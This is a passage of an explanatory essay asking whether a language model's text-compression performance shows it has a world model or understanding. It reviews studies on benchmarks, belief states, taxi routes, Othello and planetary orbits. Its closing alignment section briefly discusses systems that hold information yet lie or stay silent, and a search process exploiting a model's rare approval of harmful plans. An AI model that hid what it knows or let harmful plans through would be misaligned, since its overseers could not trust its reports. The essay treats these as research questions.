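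The sizes are only rough measures of the model's log loss. To save time, Haddadi and Teahan stored the rank of each correct token in the model's list of guesses and compressed the ranks with BZip2, a general-purpose program. They also reduced the model's parameters to 4-bit precision. The tokenizer probably split the misspelled words into many more tokens, since compressing them took twice as long. A larger model at full precision might do much better, so the difference between the rows is more informative than the rates.

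How well a model compressed text did not usefully predict its rank on images or sound. Li, Guo and colleagues tested 13 of their models on grayscale patches from news photographs and on radio recordings, and all 13 made the files larger. Llama 2 70B compressed news text best but expanded the images to 194% of their original size, while Llama 2 13B expanded them to 159%. CodeLlama 7B did best on sound, at 146%.

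Delétang and colleagues compressed grayscale patches to 53.4% of their original size with Llama 2 7B, whereas the same model expanded the news images to 182%. The difference probably again comes from the conversion to tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues gave the models tokens that each stand for a single byte and seldom appear in ordinary text. The relation between text compression and benchmark scores therefore cannot support the claim that a model understands more if it compresses images well.

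### A curve instead of a line for code

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer code models. At first they found no clear correlation, partly because base models often answer in the wrong format. On one benchmark, the researchers could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2 3B's answers.

They therefore trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers, which reduced StarCoder2's empty answers to one. They also replaced the three Python benchmarks with a broader set that covers several languages and includes repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs. For compression, they used code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. With these changes, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. In other words,

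score ≈ e^(a − b × bits per character)

where a and b are constants. Under this formula, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If one saving raises the score from 10% to 20%, the next one of the same size raises it to 40%. Over a narrow range such a curve is almost straight, which is how Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, since scores stop at 100%.

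The evidence that the curve fits better than the line is modest. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for the line. But the first may be an error in the logarithm of the score and the second an error in the score itself, which would make them incomparable. They also take the fact that extra training moved models closer to the curve as a sign that the training works, which partly assumes the relation they are testing. The fit was clearly worse on single tasks, and they could hardly establish a relation on one multilingual benchmark.

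### The common effect of scale

Larger models trained on more text usually compress better and score higher, so the correlation might arise because scale improves both. A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a measure of scale has a correlation of −0.95 with bits per character and 0.95 with scores. The correlation that remains between bits and scores among models of equal scale is

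(−0.93 + 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ −0.28

The 0.95 is only an assumption, but it shows that a correlation of −0.93 could mostly reflect scale.

Comparing models of similar size is a more direct test. The correlation, calculated from Huang and colleagues' published results on web pages, is −0.81 among the seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters and −0.31 among the six largest models. These figures are rough because the groups are small and the scores of the six largest models differ by only 2.2 points. Li, Guo and colleagues compared compression with scores on two benchmarks for seven models of 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, comes to 0.96 between compression of code and a programming test, and 0.75 between compression of scientific papers and exam questions.

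Parameter count does not fully explain why better compression goes with greater ability. CodeLlama 7B is Llama 2 7B with further training on code. That training lowered its compression rate on Python from 0.354 to 0.268 bits per character and raised its average coding score from 13.8% to 32.7%, without changing its size. But both improvements still share a cause, which is the additional training on relevant text.

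The cause of the correlation matters little for ranking models. Someone choosing between two base models of a similar kind can compress fresh text on the relevant subject and expect the better compressor to be better at related tasks, unless their compression results are close. Huang and colleagues found that about 3 million characters are enough for this comparison. The correlation does not show that lowering a model's code length by some other method would raise its ability by the same amount.

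### Equal loss with different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed experimentally that networks with the same loss can differ in ability. They trained networks to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The training sentences came from artificial sources with known probabilities, so the researchers could tell when a network had reached the lowest possible loss. They then measured how well a simple classifier could read other information about a sentence from the network's internal values.

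In one experiment, the researchers used a randomly generated grammar to produce the sentences, and the classifier had to identify grammatical categories that never appear in the text. They compared a normally trained network with one they had trained to do badly on such tasks while keeping its loss low. They also tested a "lookup table", whose only internal values are the correct probabilities for the hidden words.

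| Network | Loss | Accuracy, task A (%) | Accuracy, task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Deliberately harmful training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table had the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy. In other experiments, larger networks were 2 to 7 points more accurate than smaller ones with the same loss, and accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling. At least in these artificial settings, size and training can improve a network in ways that the loss does not measure.

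Liu and colleagues explain the difference by flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Many parameter settings give the same loss, and the randomness of ordinary training tends to move a network towards the flatter ones. They study a small transformer that predicts one hidden bracket in a string with equal numbers of left and right brackets. The network can find the missing bracket by counting both kinds, or by combining many random features in a way that gives the right answer for every valid string. Both methods predict perfectly, but only the first represents the count. They prove that the flattest solution is the one that counts, and that a network with this solution can learn from ten examples to count the imbalance in arbitrary strings, with a probability of at least 99.9%.

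This supports Queloz and Beckmann's point that quite different structures can compress the same data, so compression cannot show what an individual model represents. Real language models are still some way from the lowest possible loss, so the experiments do not show how much these differences in structure matter for them. Using a simple classifier also limits the test, since a more powerful one might extract more from the lookup table.

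### Information kept inside the network

Another study looks inside the models but uses the word "compression" differently. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat training as lossy compression, in which a network discards information about its input that does not help it predict what follows. They estimate how much a network's internal values Z reveal about the input X and about the following text Y, and define

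optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. In the main comparison, X is the current token and Y is the next one. A value near 1 means that the network keeps little information about the current token except what helps predict the next.

Across 47 open-weight models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, much weaker than the correlations for code length. Optimality and code length are not interchangeable, because a network could discard useless information and still predict badly. Optimality had no clear correlation (0.07) with the benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions.

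The average score correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much a model's internal values reveal about which of two answers people prefer. Llama models had more of this information after the training that makes them assistants. Conklin and colleagues also estimate that most of the information in the models concerns the last few tokens. They cannot measure longer contexts directly with their method, so they can't tell whether the remaining information describes anything like a state of the world.

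### Assistants and newer models

Further training of a base model also breaks the link between compression and ability. Training a model to give good answers as an assistant can make it worse at predicting arbitrary text even as it becomes more useful. Huang and colleagues excluded such models for this reason, so their results do not apply directly to the assistants most people use.

The models that Huang and colleagues tested date from early 2024 at the latest, and the newest that Xuyang and colleagues tested also date from 2024. Extending the results to the models of 2026 would be difficult. Many leading models are available only through services that do not give the full probabilities, so outsiders cannot calculate their code lengths. Researchers can still test open-weight models, but they would need harder benchmarks. Average accuracy was already above 80% on one of the 12 benchmarks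 that Huang and colleagues used, and they attribute that benchmark's weaker correlation with compression to this. Many newer models have also been trained on images, so their compression of photographs could not show what a model learns about images from text alone.

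## Whether good prediction requires a world model

According to premise 4, the knowledge that lets a model predict data well is a world model. Networks with equal loss can differ in ability, so code length alone cannot settle whether this is true. However, there is a mathematical argument that the best possible predictor must keep track of hidden states in whatever produces its data. How much this argument supports premise 4 depends on the definition of "world model".

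### Four meanings of "world model"

Researchers use "world model" to mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last. The table illustrates them with a model that predicts the turns taxis take in a city.

| Meaning | Taxi example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the data | Which turns usually follow which | Measure code length on new routes |
| Record of hidden states | Which intersection the taxi has reached | Read the intersection from the model's internal values, then alter those values and check whether the predictions change to match |
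| Rules for how states change | Which intersection each turn leads to | Compare different routes to the same place, or force detours |
| Causal structure | How closing a bridge would affect traffic | Predict the effects of changes that never occurred in the data |

Premise 4 defines a world model as a record of hidden states together with rules for how they change, and gzip has neither. The definition does not require causal structure, which the raw compression rate cannot reveal, as the example of rain and wet streets showed.

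Researchers usually look for a record of hidden states by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the state from a network's internal values. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so it is also important to do the second half of the test, which is to alter those values.

### The argument from optimal prediction

Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others have developed since the 1980s, sorts histories by what they imply about the future. A history is everything observed so far. As *What Is a Macrostate?* explains, two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for all futures:

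P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

Once a predictor has the current causal state, the rest of the history doesn't improve its predictions. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* concludes that an optimal predictor can use these states alone, for any reasonable measure of loss. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) shows that the causal states are the minimal representation that allows accurate prediction.

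Despite their name, causal states don't determine what would happen after an intervention. They depend only on the probabilities of the data, so both accounts of rain and wet streets have the same causal states. The argument therefore cannot show that a predictor has causal structure in the sense used in the table.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example. A source repeats a pattern of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states, here called A (the next symbol is 0), B (the next is 1) and C (the next is random). An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out the state from the symbols. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. If η is the row of these probabilities, observing a symbol x changes it to

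η′ = η T(x) / sum of the entries of η T(x)

For each pair of states, the matrix T(x) contains the probability that the source, when in the first state, emits x and moves to the second. The table is for an observer who sees 1, then 0, then 1.

| Symbols so far | A | B | C | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Probability that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
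| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The opening 1 is twice as likely to have come from B, which always emits 1, as from C, which emits 1 half the time. B leads to C and C leads to A, so the new belief is 2/3 for C and 1/3 for A. After three symbols, the observer always knows the state.

Three of the four rows give the same probability for the next symbol but different probabilities for the one after it. A predictor that treated those rows as the same would predict the next symbol just as well but the following one worse. This is why training on the next token alone can still favour a network that keeps information about the more distant future.

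The example also shows that predictors that need this information can store it in different ways. A predictor that uses no earlier symbols needs 1 bit per symbol. Using the last one, two or three symbols reduces this to 0.92, 0.67 and 0.33 bits, and 0.33 is the entropy. The best of these predictors can be a table that gives a prediction for each of the six three-symbol strings that occur. The table lists 010 and 011 separately, although both mean that the source is in state A. It compresses exactly as well as a predictor that represents the three states, so we cannot tell the two apart by code length.

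### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent belief states by training small ones on sources with three to five hidden states. For a source called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the space of the network's 64 internal values on which its activity formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state was paired with which input, so the regression had not simply imposed it.

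A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The representations therefore contained information that was not needed to predict the next symbol. The full set of belief states appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. A hand-built transformer from separate work predicts this source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

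These experiments showed that the information was present, but Shai and colleagues did not alter it to see whether the networks used it. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave the models long strings made up of two or three different letters, generated by 40 small hidden-state sources, 30 of which they had designed themselves. The models were not trained further, so they had to learn each source from context.

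After enough letters, a linear probe could recover the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and source. Replacing the relevant internal values with others that encoded a suitable belief left the predictions about as good as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. So, at least for small sources, language models can track a hidden state in context and use it, which is more than matching and counting. This means in-context learning and world models are not strict alternatives.

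However, the models' predictions typically took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, whereas Delétang and colleagues' chunks had only 2,048 characters, and photographs come from a far more complicated source. The final predictions were also much worse than the probe results would suggest. In the median case, Qwen3.5 9B predicted about as well as a Markov predictor that used the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found evidence that Qwen's internal values contained more useful information than its final output reflected. Code length may therefore underestimate what a model represents, as well as overestimate it.

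Nobody can list the hidden states in ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. An existing language model generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea slightly altered its internal values in one of eight ways, arranged in a ring. The alteration usually stayed the same from one token to the next but sometimes changed to one of its two neighbours on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

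A probe identified the active alteration from this network's internal values 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. The R² for the full belief state was only 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a network trained on text in which the alteration could jump to any of the other seven, so knowing the rules of the ring added little. The planted variable supplied only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence per token. A network can evidently track a variable that saves so few bits, but not very accurately.

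### Small losses and missing states

The mathematical argument applies to optimal predictors, and real models are not optimal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a nearly optimal predictor need not have nearly the right states. They study worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for which moves are allowed in each. If a model allows exactly the right next moves after every possible sequence, it also allows exactly the right longer sequences. But a model can get almost every next move right without representing the state at all.

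One example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but its suggested move is legal in more than 99% of states. If the players choose at random among the columns that still have room, 1/7 is also the correct probability until a column fills up, so the model's code length is ideal for most of the game.

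As with rare facts, a bad prediction at one turn in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the average log loss, but if that turn is the only way across a river, the model's map has a serious error.

To find such errors, Vafa and colleagues use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about machines with a finite number of states. In the smallest machine that describes a set of rules, any two states differ in which continuations they allow, though it may take a long continuation to tell them apart. For one pair of Connect 4 boards, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. The theorem groups histories by the continuations they allow, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that causal states are defined by the same grouping.

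They turn the theorem into two tests. The same-state test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The different-state test takes sequences that lead to different states and measures how many of the continuations that should distinguish them the model gets right. (Vafa and colleagues call these tests "compression" and "distinction", but they do not measure code length.)

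### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. The table gives their results in percent.

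| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Same-state test | Different-state test (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Shortest, lengths varied | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

All three networks were excellent by the usual measures. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints. But both networks trained on shortest routes did very badly on the new tests. For the last column, the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced just 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the first network fell from 99% to 69%.

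The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the routes of the network trained on random walks. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction matched Manhattan much more closely.

The same-state test is harsh because a single wrong difference between the continuations makes a pair of sequences fail completely, so a score of 50% does not mean half the map is wrong. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of the turns were random, so it must have learned much of how the streets connect. It had about 40 times as many training tokens as the network trained on shortest routes, but the amount of data alone probably does not explain its success. The network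 trained on varied lengths had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route network and did no better with detours. Random walks include turns that efficient drivers never make, and predicting them requires knowing more of the map.

A network can therefore achieve low loss on a narrow set of routes without learning the rules it would need to handle departures from them. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models solving seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fully determined the arrangement, but scored only 21% on the same-state test. That result is from 2024 and does not show how current models would perform.

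### Othello: a board or many local rules

The board game Othello has been central to the debate about world models because its hidden state is easy to check. Players place disks on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's disks. In 2023, Kenneth Li and other researchers trained transformers to predict moves from game transcripts, without supplying the rules or the board. The networks almost always predicted legal moves, and probes could read the board from their internal values. When the researchers altered those values to change a disk, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Neel Nanda and others later found that a simple linear probe works well if it labels disks as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

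In 2024, another group studied such a network's internal computations and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that each deal with a few squares. The two findings are compatible, since many such rules together could produce a mostly accurate board. The dispute is over whether the network has one general procedure for updating the board or many special cases that might fail in unusual positions, and a probe would find the board in both cases.

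Vafa and colleagues' tests found a clear difference between two of Li's networks that had scored almost the same on earlier measures. The network trained on artificial games did well on both the same-state and different-state tests, and played almost perfectly when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. The network trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed at once when forced to make unexpected moves. As in the taxi experiments, training on a wide range of sequences seems to have produced more general rules than training on expert choices.

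In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how networks trained on Othello adapt to new tasks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on 100 examples. A network that generalises from the board should give the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Before the new task, the transformer's predicted moves were legal 99.9% of the time. On the new task, it scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the same as a transformer that had never been trained on Othello.

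The transformer was more likely to confuse different boards if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Mamba, another type of network, to output the board, its boards often had disks wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to choose legal moves, which is all the original task rewards.

Their own results also contain evidence on the other side. They trained networks to identify which player had more disks, and a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Learning to predict moves first improved all five types of network on all three tasks the researchers tried. It had therefore given the networks information about the board that they could use for other tasks, even if they did not generalise from it as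 consistently as a player would.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In the same study, the researchers tested whether a network that predicts the positions of planets learns the physics behind their motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeated the last known position.

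They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Given the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. It found a different and meaningless law for each of five sets of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same amount of training data.

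These orbits could be predicted without Newton's law, because each simulated planet moved along an ellipse around the sun and Kepler's geometric description was enough. A small planet's mass also has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network cannot infer the mass from positions alone, even though the force depends on it. To make the task fairer, Vafa and colleagues supplied the force at two points of every test orbit and trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The formula search still failed to recover the law.

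Their tests measure how a network generalises after further training, which is not quite the same as what it represents. The network might have represented the relevant quantities in a form that the further training did not pick up, while the simple method had the advantage of receiving them directly. Even so, learning to predict orbits almost perfectly did not give this network a law that it could readily apply to forces, and it showed no sign of having learned why the planets move as they do.

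The researchers also ran a small experiment with three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the positions in five solar systems and the size of the force at 10 of the 450 points in each system, without indicating that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the training text of all three models, so they must have failed to recognise that it applied.

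### Theorems about agents

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved stronger results about agents, which choose actions instead of only predicting data. In 2024 they showed that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In 2025, with two co-authors, they proved a related result for agents that can achieve many multi-step goals. An observer can work out how likely each action is to lead to each state from such an agent's choices between suitable goals, and so reconstruct a model of the environment.

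These theorems do not apply to Chinchilla compressing photographs, because they assume success at tasks rather than low log loss. A compressor's predictions don't change what comes next, and nobody tests whether it can achieve goals. The taxi network trained on shortest routes shows why the assumption matters. It predicted turns almost perfectly but could not handle detours, so it lacked the general competence from which the theorems derive a world model.

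### Writing a program instead of predicting

A model that has found the rule behind some data might also be able to state it. In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ask models to write a short program that prints a given sequence exactly. The length of any correct program is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Unlike arithmetic coding, this method does not require the receiver to have the model.

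One of their examples is a sequence of 74 bytes that includes runs such as 110, 113, 116 and so on up to 173. A language model soon learns to predict each run, but encoding the jump from 173 to 156, where a new run starts, takes 11 bits. A program can describe a whole run in about 24 bits. For the whole sequence, arithmetic coding with the language model takes 416 bits, and the program takes 320.

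The table compares the two approaches on sequences of at most 128 bytes. GPT-4o wrote the programs. For arithmetic coding, Yoran and colleagues used SeqCoder, their own model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Data | GPT-4o: correct programs (%) | Length of correct programs relative to gzip's output | Arithmetic coding: raw rate (%) | gzip: raw rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5 | 1.34 | 69.7 | 114.7 |
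| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4 | 1.43 | 31.9 | 62.1 |
| DNA | 50.3 | 1.73 | 75.0 | 118.2 |
| Wikipedia | 54.2 | 1.94 | 61.1 | 78.2 |
| Output of random programs | 44.7 | 1.65 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

GPT-4o's correct programs were longer on average than gzip's output for every kind of data. In a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for natural data, more than 95% just repeated the input in some form. The contrast between predicting data and describing it with a program was clearest in SeqCoder. When used as a predictor, it compressed 8-bit speech to about half the size of gzip's output, but it wrote correct programs for fewer than 0.1% of the same kind of sequences, although it had trained on a million pairs of programs and outputs.

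For natural data, this failure is only weak evidence about world models. Speech contains noise, so even the shortest exact program for 128 samples would probably have to contain most of their information. A predictor can save bits by being roughly right about each sample, but a program with one wrong byte fails completely. The outputs of random programs are a fairer test because they are known to have short descriptions. On these outputs, a larger SeqCoder with 8 billion parameters wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new sequences and compressed the data to 38% of its original size, better than arithmetic coding. It had learned to find the kind of rules it was trained on, but could not do the same for real recordings or text.

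GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures may not reflect what current models can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did only slightly better in the original tests, averaging 57.2% correct compared with GPT-4o's 56.5%. The test's public leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, still listed no newer models in June 2026, so it cannot show whether today's models have closed the gap.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran a related test on recent models in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language and gave shorter programs more weight. This let them calculate the exact probability of every possible answer, as a small-scale version of Solomonoff's predictor would. The models saw examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and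 had to predict its output for a new input, or continue an output one symbol at a time.

The best models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But of the 46 model configurations whose probabilities the researchers could examine, 45 were further from the exact predictor than a baseline that gave every next symbol the same probability. Larger models gave more correct answers without getting closer to the exact probabilities. Their predictions could still be rational, because nobody told the models which programming language produced the data or how to weight its programs. A model with different expectations about which programs were likely could answer correctly and still assign different probabilities from the exact predictor.

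## What compression says about alignment

According to premise 5, a model that has a world model understands in a sense that matters for AI alignment. Several well-known arguments about alignment depend on this premise or on similar ones about prediction. In these arguments, words such as "know" and "understand" can refer to at least four properties of a system: having information, using it in tasks other than the one the system was trained for, reporting it truthfully, and acting on it to pursue the goals people have given the system.

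A system can compress data well without being aligned. Suppose an engineer trains a program to predict a river's level, and it compresses new measurements very well. One town connects the program to a barrier that closes when a flood is likely. Someone else connects a copy to a loudspeaker that announces the opposite of every forecast. Both copies compress the measurements to the same length, which is evidence that the program has information about the river, but not evidence about what the rest of the system does with that information.

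| Property | What code length shows | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Having information | A short code for new data is evidence of it, if the information saves enough bits to notice | Read the information from the model's internal values, then alter those values |
| Using it across tasks | Correlated with it among base models, but networks with equal loss can differ | Try the model on new tasks |
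| Reporting it truthfully | Very little | Ask questions that most writers answer wrongly |
| Acting on it for given ends | Nothing | Observe what the system does when it could do otherwise |

Giving truthful answers shortens a language model's code length only when the text itself is truthful. Suppose a question often occurs in writing, and 70% of writers give the same wrong answer while 30% give the right one. A model that matches these shares needs 0.88 bits per answer on average, while a model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% needs 4.66 bits. Training on log loss would therefore favour the first model, even if both contained the same information about which answer is right.

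### Understanding what produced the text

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. He reasoned that people write what they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a system that predicts their words well enough must have worked out something about those causes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has similarly argued that a model has to understand the preceding sentences to predict the next word really well.

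The argument depends mostly on the words "well enough", and Sutskever did not give a threshold above which good prediction guarantees understanding. An optimal predictor has to track any hidden states that affect its predictions, but the networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits predicted almost perfectly without learning the rules they were tested for.

Sutskever offered a more mathematical version in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. Suppose C(X) is the compressed length of a dataset X. Apart from a small constant, a good compressor should satisfy

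C(X followed by Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

because it can use patterns in X to compress Y. The difference between the two sides measures the structure that X and Y share. If X is text and Y is photographs, this is an estimate of the quantity discussed earlier, K(images) − K(images | text).

The estimate can be very poor with a real compressor. Suppose X is a megabyte of random bytes and Y is an exact copy of it. An ideal compressor would need only a few extra bytes to encode Y after X, but gzip can refer back only 32 kilobytes, so it would find no shared structure. Sutskever's ideal is the Kolmogorov compressor, which no computer can run. He suggested that training a large neural network approximates its search through programs.

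The theory also supports weaker claims about the world than those made in the interview. In Sutskever's sense, a compressor has low regret if it gains nearly all the benefit available from X. Sutskever noted that X might provide no benefit, for example because it is random noise. Low regret therefore guarantees that a learner has not missed much, but not that text contains anything useful about photographs, or that the shared structure amounts to a world model.

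Sutskever conceded that one can explain the behaviour of GPT models without the theory. A repeating pattern in a document will probably continue, and a model that has learned this will predict well. This resembles the in-context explanation of Chinchilla's results. As a test outside text, he pointed to image GPT, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next pixel. The better a version predicted pixels, the better a linear classifier could use its internal values to identify objects in CIFAR-10 pictures. On ImageNet, the largest version, with about 6 billion parameters, came close to, but did not match, the best methods of the time for learning from unlabelled images.

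Image GPT's results are good evidence that predicting pixels can give a network information about what pictures show. However, the model learned from images, so the results do not show what a model can learn about images from text. As with benchmark scores, greater model size may also have improved both prediction and classification. Sutskever added that the theory does not explain why a linear classifier is enough to read the information.

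More recently, Sutskever has put less emphasis on scale. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. The interview, again with Patel, opens by discussing the "jaggedness", or unevenness, of models' abilities. This is compatible with the 2023 claim, since a model may predict some kinds of text well enough and others not. But when abilities are uneven, it is risky to infer from a low average loss that a model understands a particular subject.

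### Knowing what people value

If predicting people requires understanding them, a strong predictor should also know what they value. This would matter for the problem of specifying what people want, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) long emphasised. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, someone whose mother is inside a building in danger asks a wish-granting device to move her farther from its centre. The wish doesn't include her safety, so the device could grant it by throwing her out.

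Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 was evidence that this problem is easier than MIRI had expected. His argument has three steps:

1. A solution would be a function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
2. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally does what users mean instead of following their words too literally.
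3. Later models should therefore be able to serve as such a function.

Barnett distinguished this from understanding human values, because a system could understand them and still lie or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

Compression adds little to this argument. Barnett's evidence is how a model behaved after further training, not the model's code length. Code length would be a poor measure of moral knowledge anyway. Like a photograph's class label, a verdict of right or wrong carries very little information, at most 1 bit.

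The third step matters most. In the replies to Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting which answers people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a value into the system's preferences, and that having it in the predictive model does not do this. The complexity of human values makes this harder because more has to go right.

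One commenter restated Barnett's answer as a short program that queries GPT about what is good, which is short because the complicated part is already in the model. Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside the system could follow its whole chain of reasoning.

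In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, Barnett's side can argue that K(values | model) is much smaller than K(values). One reply makes a similar point about how complex a goal is once the system already has a model of the world. But even if values have a short description given the model, training may not select it. There are about a million 20-bit descriptions. One might point to what people value, and another to whatever the model's raters will approve of. Ratings can't distinguish the two in cases where they agree.

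Some commenters questioned the division between predicting and preferring. One asked what evidence shows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Code length cannot provide that evidence, because a system that prefers an answer can give it the same probability as a system that only predicts it. Another commenter, VojtaKovarik, accepted that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty was making powerful systems keep caring in new situations and under strong pressure to achieve results.

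Such pressure matters even when a model rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model correctly rejects 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans and wrongly approves the other one. Someone who asks it about a single harmful plan will seldom be misled, but a program that searches through 100,000 harmful plans will find about 100 that the model approves. If those plans also score well on the program's other criteria, it will choose one of them. A model that judges plans as reliably as an ordinary person may therefore be good enough to advise people but not to control a powerful search.

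*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* proposes a less demanding target than AI systems that share all human values. Much of the safety would come from systems rejecting options for rogue behaviour, whatever their long-term aims. Their motives could be quite unlike ours, as long as they behaved safely on every dangerous input they actually met. This would leave much less to specify. But a test of whether a system meets this target would have to concentrate on dangerous inputs, which may be so rare that the system's behaviour on them would not show up in an average over ordinary text.

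### Reading out what a predictor knows

Barnett's proposal also assumes that a model's answers reflect the relevant information it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this assumption can fail even for an excellent predictor.

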